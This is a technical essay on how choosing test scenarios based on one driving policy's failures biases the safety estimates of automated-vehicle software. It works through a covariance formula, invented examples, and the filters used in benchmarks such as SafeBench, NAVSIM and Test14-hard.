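# Bias in driving-safety tests when the choice of scenarios depends on the driving policy

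## What a selected set of scenarios measures

Developers of automated vehicles test their driving software largely in simulation. They use a selected set of short traffic situations because they cannot run the software through every situation they have recorded or could imagine. This selection can introduce policy-dependent bias, an error in which the failure rate on the selected set differs from the rate in ordinary driving by a different amount for each version of the software. The bias is worst when the selection was based on the behaviour of one version. For example, engineers may have collected the situations in which last year's release crashed, or trained a model on those crashes to predict which situations are difficult. A newer release can then look safer or more dangerous than it is.

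### Policies, scenarios and re-simulation

A vehicle's driving policy is the software that decides how it moves. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) defines a policy as a mapping from observations to actions. The observations are sensor readings, and the actions are steering, throttle and braking. A new release counts as a new policy even if the engineers changed very little, since any change may alter which scenarios the vehicle fails in.

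A scenario is a short driving situation in which a developer runs and scores a policy. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes logical scenarios, which give ranges for quantities such as speed and position, from concrete scenarios, which fix every value. For example, "a cyclist crosses during a left turn, at 10 to 25 km/h" is a logical scenario, and it becomes concrete when the speed is set to 18 km/h and the starting point, weather and all other values are fixed. A simulator can run only concrete scenarios.

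Many concrete scenarios come from recordings. A fleet of vehicles stores what its sensors perceived, and the developer later re-simulates the log: the simulator rebuilds the road, the signals and the other road users, and hands the recorded vehicle over to the policy under test. The test is closed-loop if the policy's actions feed back into the situation. A policy that brakes earlier than the recorded vehicle did will be somewhere else a second later, will receive different observations, and will drift further from the log as the run goes on. (An open-loop test only compares the action a policy proposes with the action on record, so it cannot produce the collision that the proposal would have caused.)

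The drift can cause false collisions, because a simulated car that merely replays its recorded path may drive into a vehicle ahead that is no longer where it was in the recording. In *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation* (2024), Farid, Schleede and colleagues at the robotaxi developer Zoox acknowledge such false collisions in their data, but they judge their simulator good enough for many of its collisions to be of real concern.

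A safety figure also needs a description of the driving it applies to. The operational design domain lists the conditions a system was designed for, such as types of road, speeds and weather, but not how often they occur. Zhao and colleagues add frequencies through an "operational scenario distribution", which gives the probability of meeting each concrete scenario within the domain. This is the target distribution, the mix of scenarios that the safety claim covers. In practice, developers often approximate it with a large pool of ordinary driving logs. The claim then applies only to the extent that future driving resembles the driving in the pool, and this resemblance can weaken as roads and roadworks change.

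### Why developers select

Most driving is uneventful. Farid and colleagues re-simulated a pool of 800,000 scenarios, equal to almost 100 days of continuous driving and about 50,000 miles, and counted 1,300 simulated collisions. More than 99.8% of the runs used computing time without producing a collision.

Their appendix gives an illustrative cost for this. A developer wants to show that its software violates some safety metric no more than once in 50,000 miles, simulates ten times that distance for confidence, and rents cloud machines that run in real time at 35 miles per hour. This costs roughly $93,000 for each code change. The stated inputs give about $23,000 for a single operating area, so the total is consistent with four areas. Faster simulation or running several simulations on one machine would lower the cost.

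Rarity makes matters worse as software improves. Suppose the true failure probability is p, and the tester draws scenarios at random and wants a relative error of about ε. Norden and colleagues give the number of runs this takes as roughly

N ≈ (1 − p) / (p ε²).

Estimating a collision rate equal to the Zoox pool's with a relative error of 10% takes about 61,000 random scenarios. For a policy that fails a hundredth as often, the same relative precision takes about six million.

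Developers look for scenarios in which something is likely to go wrong. Farid and colleagues trained a model on earlier simulated collisions to give each scenario a difficulty score, which predicts how likely it is to end in a collision. Testing the highest-scoring scenarios first found collisions faster than the other sampling schemes they compared. But it skipped 8% of their clusters of similar scenarios and left them no clear way to estimate the collision rate of the whole pool without relying on historical data. They also acknowledge that training on past collisions makes the score depend on the simulator and driving software that produced those collisions.

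### The error as a covariance

To measure how far off the failure rate on such a set is, we need to define the true failure rate. Let L be a policy's loss in a scenario, equal to 1 if the policy fails and 0 if it passes. The assessor chooses what counts as failure, and Zhao and colleagues mention crashes, near-misses and disengagements by a human. The true failure rate is E[L], where E is the average over the target distribution.

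Now let s be a scenario's inclusion probability, the chance that the selection procedure takes it into the test set. For a filter that simply keeps or discards, s is 1 or 0. A scenario's share of the selected set is proportional to its share of the target distribution multiplied by s, so the measured rate is E[sL]/E[s]. Subtract the true rate:

bias = E[sL]/E[s] − E[L]

= (E[sL] − E[s]·E[L]) / E[s]

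= Cov(s, L) / E[s].

The numerator is the covariance between a scenario being selected and this policy failing it. If the selector favours scenarios in which the policy fails, the covariance is positive and the bias is pessimistic, meaning that the measured failure rate is higher than the true one. If the selector tends to miss those scenarios, the bias is optimistic. Selection uncorrelated with the policy's failures leaves no bias, however small the set. The denominator is the fraction of the target distribution that ends up in the set, so a given covariance produces a larger bias when that fraction is small.

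The formula comes from survey statistics, where people correspond to scenarios and answering a questionnaire corresponds to selection. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives it in this form and traces it to work by Hartley and Ross in 1954 on the bias of ratio estimators. For an existing set, with s equal to 1 for the scenarios inside it and 0 for the rest, the formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds exactly however the set was chosen. When s is a selection probability between 0 and 1, the formula gives the average error over repeated draws, exactly if every draw has the same size and approximately if the size varies.

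Flores Cervantes (2016), in *A More Unified Statistical Approach to Nonresponse and Weighting Adjustments*, discusses the approximate version, which he credits to Bethlehem. In this version, the bias relative to the true mean is the correlation between s and L multiplied by the relative spread of each. For a given correlation, a selector with very uneven inclusion probabilities therefore produces a larger bias than one with more even probabilities. Bethlehem's model also requires every probability to be above zero, which a selector with a hard cut-off violates.

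*Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”* (Meng, 2022) extends the identity to weighted averages by replacing s with the product of selection and weight. Weights of 1/s make that product constant on average, which removes the expected covariance. Importance weighting uses this idea, and it requires every scenario's inclusion probability to be known and nonzero.

The identity treats each recorded loss as correct, and Meng restricts it to data whose recorded values can be trusted. A false collision caused by a drifting log is a measurement error, which would remain even if the developer ran every scenario in the pool.

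For two policies A and B that run on the same set, s is the same for both, and the error in their measured difference follows by subtraction:

error in (rate of A − rate of B) = Cov(s, L_A − L_B) / E[s].

L_A − L_B is zero in scenarios where both policies fail or both pass. The comparison therefore depends entirely on the scenarios where only one policy fails, and on whether the selector is as likely to pick those where only A fails as those where only B fails.

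### A tilt towards hard scenarios

Developers often deliberately over-represent hard scenarios, such as those with dense traffic or poor visibility. This raises every policy's failure rate above its rate in ordinary driving, but the test may well still show which policy fails less often. Suppose the selector over-represents, by the same factor k, scenarios where only policy A fails and scenarios where only policy B fails. The measured difference between their failure rates is then k times the true difference and has the same sign.

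Policy-dependent bias arises when the two factors differ. Building the set from one policy's failures is the most direct way to make them differ, but a selection method can do so without using any information about either policy. For example, a set that overrepresents night scenes penalises whichever policy is weaker at night, and can reverse the two policies' ranking if the other is weaker by day.

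Survey researchers have argued over the same distinction. The COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey collected about 250,000 responses a week from American Facebook users and persistently overestimated vaccination rates. Bradley and colleagues calculated that those responses estimated the national rate no more accurately than a random sample of 20 people would. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, agreed that the survey overestimated the level but said it was meant to follow trends and compare places, which a biased survey can do if the bias stays roughly constant. They found that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did in late March 2021. By early May, the rank correlation between the survey's state estimates and official figures had reached 0.8.

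Reinhart and Tibshirani were defending a survey they help run, but the two calculations do not conflict, because one concerns a level and the other a ranking. They could defend the survey because official vaccination counts let them check that its bias stayed constant. A developer with a new policy has no such record unless someone has run that policy on an unselected sample of scenarios. A set made of one policy's failures is also especially unlikely to have the same bias for every policy.

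### An invented example

In an invented example, the target distribution is a pool of 10,000 equally likely scenarios. Policies A and B each fail 100 of them, with 40 failures in common, so each has a true failure rate of 1%. The developer builds a test set from A's 100 failures. A is therefore the source policy, meaning the policy whose failures influenced the selection. Engineers then repair A, and the repaired version passes all 100 scenarios in the test set but fails 60 others that A used to pass.

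| Policy | True rate | Failures in the set of 100 | Measured rate | Cov(s, L) | Bias = Cov(s, L)/E[s] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 100 | 100% | 0.0099 | +0.99 |
| B | 1% | 40 | 40% | 0.0039 | +0.39 |
| Repaired A | 0.6% | 0 | 0% | −0.00006 | −0.006 |

The set contains one scenario in a hundred, so E[s] = 0.01. A fails exactly the selected scenarios, so E[sL] is also 0.01. The covariance is 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and dividing by 0.01 gives a bias of 0.99. Adding the true rate of 0.01 gives a measured rate of 100%. B fails 40 of the selected scenarios, or 0.004 of the pool, so its covariance is 0.004 − 0.0001 = 0.0039, its bias is 0.39 and its measured rate is 40%. Repaired A fails none of the selected scenarios, so its covariance is 0 − 0.01 × 0.006 = −0.00006 and its bias is −0.006. Adding its true rate of 0.006 gives a measured rate of zero.

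The formula for differences also works here. A and B are equally safe, so any measured gap between them is error. Each fails 60 scenarios that the other passes, and the set includes all of A's 60 and none of B's. Cov(s, L_A − L_B) is therefore 0.006, and dividing by 0.01 gives the 60-point gap between 100% and 40%.

The optimistic error is 0.6 of a percentage point, while the pessimistic errors are 39 and 99. It is nevertheless the largest optimistic error possible with a true rate of 0.6%, because a measured rate cannot fall below zero. If the repair had broken 160 scenarios instead of 60, the measured rate would still be 0%, but the true rate would be 1.6%, higher than before the repair.

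A very small correlation is enough to produce this effect. The correlation between selection and the failures of repaired A is about −0.008, which most analysts would treat as zero. Meng estimated a similarly small correlation, about −0.005, between taking part in a large survey on the 2016 American presidential election and supporting Donald Trump. At that value, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, give an estimate about as accurate as one from a simple random sample of 400.

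### Finding failures and estimating their rate

The set of A's failures may still be the best one available for the engineers who repair A. Every scenario in it reproduces a fault, and rerunning the scenario after the repair shows whether the fault is gone. This work needs no failure rate or target distribution. Software engineers call it debug testing and distinguish it from acceptance testing, which assesses a system's existing quality to build confidence for deployment. For Zhao and colleagues, the key difference is whether the test cases come from the distribution of actual use.

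Like acceptance testing, a safety claim requires an unbiased estimate of the policy's failure rate, whether the claim is that the policy fails in fewer than one scenario in 100,000 or that it fails less often than human drivers do. A release rule with a fixed threshold requires the same. A rule that the new release must be no worse than the current one has a weaker requirement, because a bias common to both releases cancels in the difference, but Cov(s, L_new − L_old) must still be close to zero. Norden and colleagues list unbiasedness as a requirement for a testing framework and say that previous performance, among other influences, must not distort an estimate of risk, but a set of old failures is selected entirely by previous performance.

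To tell how much safer fixing bugs has made a vehicle, a team needs to know how often those bugs would cause failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems by E. Adams, in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", which each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal operation. A team could fix hundreds of these and barely reduce the failure rate. Driving tests carry the same risk when a search returns any failure it can find, however rare. Norden and colleagues object that such searches often produce exotic adversarial scenarios, which give engineers little help in deciding what to fix first.

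A small model, which Zhao and colleagues adapt from earlier work on software reliability, shows when directed testing does better than random testing. A vehicle has one fault, which causes a failure with probability q in a scenario from the target distribution. The tester runs t scenarios, and any failure leads to a complete fix. After t random scenarios, the expected failure rate is q(1 − q)^t. If each directed test instead finds the fault with probability d, the expected rate is q(1 − d)^t, which is lower exactly when d exceeds q.

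The advantage of directed testing depends on how common the faulty type of scenario is in real driving. Suppose the tester divides the budget equally among n types of scenario, and the fault is confined to one type. Directed testing does better than random testing if that type makes up far less than 1/n of real driving, because random testing would rarely reach it. It does worse if the type is far more common than 1/n, because most of its runs test other types. The model also assumes that a fix never introduces a new fault. That assumption fails for repaired A, which has 60 new failures, and a set made only of A's old failures contains none of the scenarios where they occur.

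Directed tests can still help estimate an overall failure rate if the tester multiplies each scenario type's failure rate by that type's share of real driving and sums the results. Zhao and colleagues note that a supposedly more efficient procedure, such as an optimisation algorithm, normally generates the concrete scenarios within each type. Unless the tester knows that procedure's sampling probabilities and weights the results to correct for them, each type's estimated failure rate has its own covariance error, which using the correct shares between types does not remove.

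## Tracing which policies shaped the choice of scenarios

An auditor cannot determine the covariance between selection and failure from the finished test set alone. Two sets may contain the same number of left turns and pedestrians even though one was drawn at random and the other came from a list of last year's crashes. The auditor therefore starts with how the set was built. For each step that added or removed scenarios, the auditor asks whether a different policy on the vehicle or in the simulator would have changed the result. If so, the policy used at that step is a source policy, and the auditor should record its version.

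A driving policy can influence the choice of scenarios at five points. In the table, a planner is the part of the driving software that chooses the vehicle's path, and a label is a recorded outcome from which a selector learns to recognize difficult scenarios.

| Entry point | Evidence to ask for | Bias to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle that recorded the logs | Who or what drove, software version, routes and hours | Optimistic for policies that get into situations the recording driver avoided |
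| Trigger that saved the logs | Trigger definitions and thresholds, version on board, share of untriggered driving kept | Pessimistic for the version on board, optimistic for a successor repaired on those events |
| Filter on a planner's score | Planner version, cut-off, scores of the discarded scenarios | Pessimistic for that planner and similar ones if the filter keeps poor scores, optimistic if it drops them |
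| Labels that trained a selector | Policies and simulator version behind the labels, dates | Pessimistic for the labelling policies, optimistic for a policy with new kinds of failure |
| Search against the policy under test | Every run including passes, starting points, budget, stopping rule | Pessimistic for that policy, by an amount that depends on the search |

These directions are starting guesses, and a set that has passed through several steps can combine errors of opposite sign.

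### Logs carry the recording driver's choices

Whoever drove the recording vehicle chose its speed, its following distance and when it pulled out, and other road users reacted to those choices. A driver who stays well back from lorries records few close cut-ins. A policy that follows more closely will encounter them more often on the road than they appear in the logs. Drawing scenarios at random from the logs does not correct this, because close cut-ins are underrepresented in the whole pool.

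Crashes are scarce in the logs too, since drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts before anyone is hit. Even the dangerous interactions that appear in a log almost always end safely, which *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a paper from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, calls survivorship bias. The paper measures the effect on world models, generative models that predict how a driving scene will continue, in this case as video. The researchers took 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents. For each one, they gave every model a frame from shortly before the crash and the path the filming car went on to take, and had the model predict what the other road users would do.

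Of two existing models started half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes and GEM in 12. In most of the other scenes, the filming car strayed from its prescribed path or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. In one of Vista's videos, a crossing van vanished. The researchers' own model, trained on accident videos as well as routine driving, generated a collision in 86 scenes. Its training clips came from the same accident collection as the test scenes, so the test footage was closer to its training data than to that of the other two models. But it generated collisions in only 8% of 50 uneventful clips from that collection, which suggests that its output depends on the traffic and not just on the look of the footage.

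If a developer used a model like Vista as a simulator, or to rank scenarios by danger, its overly optimistic predictions would make every policy look safer than it is. The effect would probably be largest for the policies that take the most dangerous actions, because they have the most collisions that the model could fail to predict.

### Triggers add the weaknesses of the software on board

Fleets cannot keep all their driving data, so vehicles save a log when something notable happens, such as a disengagement (a return to manual control) or a near-miss. Whether such an event happens depends on the policy driving the vehicle, and a disengagement also depends on how nervous the safety driver is.

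*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, distinguishes two conditions that can contribute to a near-miss. A triggering condition exposes a weakness in the system, as when glare hides the vehicle ahead from a camera. A safety-critical operational situation is traffic in which the resulting error is likely to cause harm, such as a small gap on a motorway. A near-miss usually needs both. A new policy re-simulated in the saved log faces the same small gap, but if its sensors cope with glare, most of the danger is gone. The new policy may have trouble with wet road markings instead, but the old vehicle would not have saved logs of markings it handled well. Zhang and colleagues call driven miles and disengagement reports "far from sufficient" for reasoning about risk.

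The most useful data to request are logs of driving that set off no trigger. If the fleet kept a random sample of these logs, an analyst can use it to find out what the triggers missed.

### When a new policy leaves the recorded path

Suppose a trigger saved a log because a pedestrian stepped out just as the recording vehicle went by. A policy that approaches two seconds later finds an empty crossing and passes the test without having to respond to the pedestrian. Replayed traffic can also cause a false collision when a policy brakes early. Both errors tend to grow as the new policy's driving differs more from the recording driver's, so the test is most accurate for the policy that drives most like the recording driver.

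Developers can reduce the problem by letting the simulated traffic react, but this also changes the scores. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared two planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded human driving. They ran each planner in a non-reactive mode, where other vehicles replay the log, and in a reactive mode, where they respond to the planner. With the largest training set, both planners scored lower in the reactive mode on all three test collections. On one of these, Val14, the older planner led by 2.8 points out of 100 against replayed traffic and trailed by 0.3 against reactive traffic. The older planner's lead therefore depended on the replay, but a gap of 0.3 is too small to show that the order reversed, and Pal and colleagues see no clear winner at that training size.

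"Reactive" may also describe only some road users. In Pal and colleagues' separate stress tests, background vehicles follow a standard car-following rule, while pedestrians and other non-vehicle road users still replay the log. An auditor should ask which road users react and how far the policy had strayed from the recorded path when each failure occurred.

### Filters, labels and searches

A filter on a planner's score runs one policy through the pool and keeps the scenarios where it did badly. Some filters instead discard the scenarios that a reference planner failed, on the grounds that the log must be broken or that nobody could have survived the situation. If the reference planner is later one of the policies under test, it has a perfect record on the set by construction. The survivorship paper keeps 200 scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark in which exactly one of two driving policies succeeds.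 This suits the paper's purpose, which is to test whether a world model can pick the better of two paths, but the two policies' failure rates on such a set always add up to 100%, however safe they are elsewhere.

Labels are easier to overlook, because the resulting selector is a model that doesn't identify the policies behind them. The Zoox difficulty score, for example, depends on past software and simulators, and so does every set it ranks. Researchers at Waymo have trained a broadly similar difficulty model. For a learned selector, the auditor needs the list of training runs, because the selector's date shows only when it was last fitted.

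Searches use the policy under test most directly. Each result steers the search towards scenario values that made the outcome worse, so the share of failures among its runs reflects how effective the search is as much as how the policy drives. The passes matter as much as the failures, because without the full list of attempts nobody can reconstruct how much searching it took to find the failures. Many searches run against a surrogate, a stand-in that is easier to run or access than the real policy. The surrogate then counts as a source policy, and in practice so do closely related policies.

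### SafeBench's filter

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022) used both a surrogate and a filter in *SafeBench*, and they published enough numbers to trace the effects of both. They started from eight types of pre-crash situation, such as a cyclist appearing during a turn or another driver running a red light, and laid out ten routes for each. Four generation methods filled in the details and produced 3,140 scenarios. Some of these methods searched against a surrogate policy that the team had trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

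They next ran all 3,140 scenarios on four driving policies and kept the 2,352 in which at least two policies collided. Each policy was trained with a different learning algorithm, one of them SAC, and all received the same four basic inputs, such as speed and distance to the next waypoint. The benchmark's results include these same four policies.

An invented case shows what this rule does. Let five equally safe policies each collide in half of the pool, independently of one another, and let the first four act as the filter. The rule keeps 11 scenarios in 16. When one of the four collides, its own collision supplies one of the two that the rule requires, so the scenario survives with probability 7/8. When it passes, the probability is only 1/2. Its measured collision rate is therefore

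(1/2 × 7/8) / (11/16) = 7/11 ≈ 64%,

while the fifth policy, which had no part in the filter, still measures 50%. The rule has created a gap of 14 points between equally safe policies.

Real policies do not fail independently, because some scenarios are hard for nearly all of them. Results for a fifth policy that resembles the four will have much of the same pessimistic bias. If a fifth policy instead tends to fail where the four pass, it will look better than it is, because the set excludes scenarios that only it fails.

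The four policies used to filter the scenarios collided in 78%, 83%, 78% and 60% of runs on the kept scenarios, an average of 75%. The filtering rule guarantees an average of at least 50% for any four policies, because it keeps only scenarios in which at least two of them collided. In each of the 788 discarded scenarios at most one of the four collided, so their average there cannot exceed 25%. If the policies behaved the same way when Xu and colleagues filtered the scenarios as when they scored them, the average over all 3,140 scenarios was between 56% and 62%, and filtering raised it by 13 to 19 points. The scenarios were all built to be dangerous, so even the unfiltered average does not estimate the collision rate in ordinary driving.

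The surrogate took no part in the filter, so it comes closest to a real fifth policy. Its collision rate also rose, from 49% to 79% on the scenarios of one generation method and from 73% to 81% on those of another. But the surrogate differs from the SAC policy among the four only in its random training seed, so these increases show what happens to a near copy of a policy that did take part. The similarity may also have hurt the SAC policy, which has the highest collision rate of the four and the best score in benign traffic. Xu and colleagues interpret such patterns as a trade-off between ordinary and dangerous driving, but searches aimed at a near copy of the SAC policy could produce the same pattern.

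Xu and colleagues also tested seven policies with richer inputs, such as a camera image or a bird's-eye view of the road. These collided in 67% of runs on average, 8 percentage points less than the four policies used to filter the scenarios. The richer inputs may explain the difference, and Xu and colleagues credit the bird's-eye view in particular. However, the filter would also produce a difference in this direction, and results on the kept scenarios cannot separate the two explanations. The pattern is also not uniform, since one policy with added direction inputs collided more often than its basic version (74% against 60%). Running all eleven policies on the 788 discarded scenarios would remove the filter's effect from the comparison.

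The filter also changed the mix of scenarios. It kept all but two of the 780 lane-changing and vehicle-passing scenarios, but only 164 of the 400 in which a cyclist or pedestrian appears during a turn. The two types that involve a cyclist or pedestrian fell from 25% of the set to 17%. A new policy that handles pedestrians poorly would benefit from this unintended change.

SafeBench is still useful for finding failures. Xu and colleagues wanted scenarios that are difficult for several policies at once, and their rule selects such scenarios.

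### Selecting without any policy's results

The simplest alternative is to sample by exposure, drawing scenarios as often as they occur in ordinary driving, so that no test result affects the draw. Safety-critical scenarios are rare, however, which is why developers began selecting scenarios. Xu and colleagues cite a figure of one per 30,000 miles, so a random sample of 3,000 miles would usually contain none. And if the sample comes from driving logs, the choices of the driver who recorded them still affect which scenarios it contains.

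Testers can also choose scenarios for coverage. They describe each scenario by its attributes and pick a set that spans them. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) encodes what the tested vehicle is doing, where the other road users are and what they are doing. With two other vehicles and one pedestrian, this gives 3,232 feasible combinations, from which the paper selects 100 with an algorithm called k-Center Greedy. The algorithm repeatedly adds the combination that differs most from those already chosen, measured by the number of attributes on which two combinations differ. Every omitted combination differed from at least one chosen combination in at most two of seven attributes.

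This choice did not depend on any policy's results, but it ignores how often each combination occurs on the road. Common and rare combinations count equally, so the share of the 100 scenarios that a policy fails is a poor measure of how often it would fail in real driving. A tester could weight the scenarios by exposure afterwards, but each one would then have to represent similar scenarios in which the policy might behave quite differently. The set also does not test conditions outside its attributes. Darkness is not one of those attributes, so a policy that fails only at night could pass every scenario.

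Policies affect the scenarios again later in the pipeline. A combination in ScenicRules leaves speeds, braking force and distances open, and Chang and colleagues set these with a search that runs 30 trials per scenario. The search uses the tested policy's results to choose the next values, so two policies tested on the same scenario face different versions of it. The benchmark also has 27 near-accident scenarios, which Chang and colleagues reconstructed from collision reports that California publishes about automated vehicles. The source policies for these scenarios are whichever ones the companies operating those vehicles had on the road.

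Two of the tested policies rank in opposite order on the two parts of the benchmark. On the coverage-based scenarios, a policy trained by reinforcement learning broke at least one driving rule in 97% to 98% of trials, and a rule-based policy did so in 77% to 86%. On the near-accident scenarios, the figures were 93% to 97% for the reinforcement-learning policy and 98% to 99% for the rule-based one. The adaptive search makes all these rates hard to compare, and either the search or the origin of the scenarios could have caused the reversal.

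A third approach lets people choose scenarios using criteria fixed in advance. For their stress tests, Pal and colleagues needed scenes with a car positioned to cut in or brake in front of the tested planner. They wrote down the required positions before evaluating either planner, then picked 25 of the 1,118 scenes in Val14 by hand. Because the selection was manual, they say they "cannot fully rule out an unintentional selection bias". This concern is fair, since many more than 25 scenes may have met the criteria, and the people choosing knew what they hoped to demonstrate. Drawing at random from all the scenes that met the criteria would have removed this doubt with almost no extra work.

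The newer planner scored higher than the older one without an adversary (85 to 80) but lower with an adversary that cut in and braked (54 to 67). Their at-fault collision rates were closer, at 26% and 23%, and the gap is smaller than the four percentage points that one of the 25 scenes represents. The adversary is another way for a policy to shape the scenarios. Pal and colleagues use one pretrained diffusion model both to plan and to steer the adversary, which adapts to what the tested planner does. An auditor would ask which version of the model steered the adversary in each run.

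### What type-approval rules say about who selects

Type approval is the procedure by which an authority certifies a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the procedures and technical specifications for the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. An amendment by the European Commission (2026) adds an annex of specifications for approval authorities or their technical services (the testing bodies that work for them) to assess. In a recital on automated valet parking, the European Commission calls for safety validation "through selected scenarios" but does not specify who selects them.

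The United Nations' vehicle-standards forum adopted a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. It makes manufacturers responsible for demonstrating safety, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum also worked on a companion global technical regulation. The proposal requires manufacturers to carry out virtual, track and real-world tests and document a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). At the forum's March session, Japan's representative explained that both drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

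In April 2026, the engineering society SAE proposed a clarification, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that an authority or technical service may identify scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request further tests on them. The assessor could also ask for variations to check that the evidence is representative. The manufacturer would still choose scenarios first, and the assessor would have to notice what is missing. This is much easier if the manufacturer provides a history of the scenario set along with the results.

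### An example of a provenance record

In this invented record, a developer wants to know whether release 14 of its software is safer than release 13, the current one. The target distribution is 400,000 recorded left turns in one city.

| Step | What the developer did | Source policies | Evidence on file | Expected bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Chose left turns after release 13 hit a dummy cyclist on a test track | 13 | Minutes of the meeting | None if the claim covers left turns only |
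| Recording | Logged 400,000 left turns, January to March | 11, with safety drivers | Software version in each log | Optimistic for policies that turn more boldly than 11 |
| Saving | Kept all 6,000 logs with a takeover or hard braking, and a random 5% of the rest (19,700) | 11, with safety drivers | Trigger thresholds, random seed | None if the analyst weights the two groups |
| Filter | Re-simulated the 25,700 saved logs and kept the 3,000 with the smallest gaps to other road users | 12 | Gaps for all 25,700 | Pessimistic for 12, and probably for 13 |
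| Learned selector | Ranked the 3,000 and kept the top 900 | 9 to 12, through their collisions | List of training runs, all 3,000 scores | Optimistic for new kinds of failure in 14 |
| Search | Varied speeds in 100 of the 900 and added 37 new failures | 14 | Log of every attempt | Pessimistic for 14 |
| Simulation | Let vehicles react, replayed pedestrians and cyclists | 11, through the replay | Distance from the recorded path at each failure | Either direction, larger for policies unlike 11 |

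The record shows that the 937 scenarios cannot settle the question. The filter and the learned selector probably bias the results against release 13, and the search biases them against release 14, but the relative sizes of these biases are unknown. Leaving out the 37 scenarios that came from the search removes only the bias against release 14. Reweighting cannot correct the rest, because the two cut-offs gave most of the saved logs no chance of being selected.

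The developer can also use the record to build a better test. The 25,700 saved logs still represent all 400,000 left turns if each randomly kept log counts twenty times and each triggered log counts once. The developer can draw a fresh sample from the logs using these weights and run both releases on it.

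## Measuring the effect of a filter built on one planner

A provenance record can show which planner a filter was built on and suggest which way the filter biases the results, but not by how much. If the original scenario pool still exists, a developer can measure the bias by drawing a second set from it at random, running every planner on both sets, and recording how much each planner's score changes. If the score of the planner behind the filter drops much more than the others from the random set to the filtered set, the filtered set is probably unfair to that planner.

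### NAVSIM's two filters

NAVSIM is a benchmark for planners that drive from camera and lidar data. Each planner commits to a four-second plan, which the benchmark scores from 0 to 1. A plan scores zero if it leaves the drivable area or causes a collision with another road user. Otherwise, its score is a weighted average of progress (weight 5), time to collision (weight 5) and comfort (weight 2).

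The benchmark's scenes come from a pool of 120 hours of recorded driving, much of it spent standing still or going straight at a steady speed. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), a constant-velocity agent, which holds its speed and heading, averages 79% on this pool, and the recorded human driver averages 91%. The developers removed every scene where the constant-velocity agent scored above 0.8 or the human's trajectory scored below 0.8. On the remaining scenes, the agent averages 22% and the human 95%.

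The agent's score had to fall, because the first filter removed every scene where it scored above 0.8. It fell far below 0.8 probably because the worst errors reduce a scene's score to zero, as when the agent drives straight on where the road bends and soon leaves the road.

Removing easy scenes probably lowered the human's score, since the human did well in most of those too. The second filter raised it by keeping only scenes where the human scored at least 0.8. The net effect was a gain of four points. Although neither the human nor the agent drove any differently, the gap between them grew from 12 points to 73.

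The developers added the second filter to remove annotation errors and ensure that every scene has an acceptable solution. If a labeller draws the box around a parked van too wide, the recorded car seems to hit the van, and every planner that takes the same sensible path is wrongly penalised. Removing such scenes makes the test fairer.

But the filter cannot distinguish bad labels from bad driving. A plan that breaks the time-to-collision margin loses 5 of the 12 weight points, so it scores at most 7/12, or 0.58. The filter therefore removes every scene where the human appeared to come too close to another vehicle, including those where the human really did. The real close calls matter for a safety claim, and estimating how many there were requires inspecting a sample of the removed scenes.

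A constant-velocity agent is a better source policy than a competitor's planner because nobody intends to deploy it. Planners that mostly extrapolate their own past motion will still share the agent's pessimistic bias, as the developers intended. The bias is optimistic for a planner that fails where the agent passes. For example, an agent stopped at a red light stays stopped and scores well, so the filter tends to drop the scene. A planner that creeps forward at red lights would then lose few points on the remaining scenes.

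### Test14-hard

nuPlan, the benchmark that Pal and colleagues used, sorts its recordings into 75 types of scenario, such as starting a left turn or following another vehicle. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, made two test sets from 14 of these types. For Test14-random they drew 20 scenarios of each type at random. For Test14-hard they ran 100 scenarios of each type with a planner called PDM-Closed and kept the 20 in which it scored worst. Each set should therefore hold 280 scenarios.

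PDM-Closed belongs to the family of planners that won nuPlan's 2023 competition. It is not trained on data. At each time step, it generates 15 candidate trajectories along its route, using a car-following rule called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) with different settings. It then scores the candidates and follows the one with the highest score.

Cheng and colleagues used both sets to score PDM-Closed and eight other planners, including their own PlanTF, which imitates human driving. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The table gives each planner's scores on the random and hard sets and the drop between them. In reactive simulation, the other vehicles follow the IDM rule instead of replaying the recording. Log replay is the recorded human path, which a simulated controller follows.

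| Planner | Non-reactive: random → hard | Drop | Reactive: random → hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (behind the filter) | 90.05 → 65.07 | 24.98 | 91.64 → 75.18 | 16.46 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 90.20 → 65.95 | 24.25 | 91.56 → 75.79 | 15.77 |
| RasterModel | 69.66 → 49.47 | 20.19 | 67.54 → 52.16 | 15.38 |
| PDM-Open | 52.80 → 33.51 | 19.29 | 57.23 → 35.83 | 21.40 |
| IDM | 70.39 → 56.16 | 14.23 | 72.42 → 62.26 | 10.16 |
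| GameFormer | 80.80 → 66.59 | 14.21 | 79.31 → 68.83 | 10.48 |
| PlanTF | 86.48 → 72.68 | 13.80 | 80.59 → 61.70 | 18.89 |
| GC-PGP | 55.99 → 43.22 | 12.77 | 51.39 → 39.63 | 11.76 |
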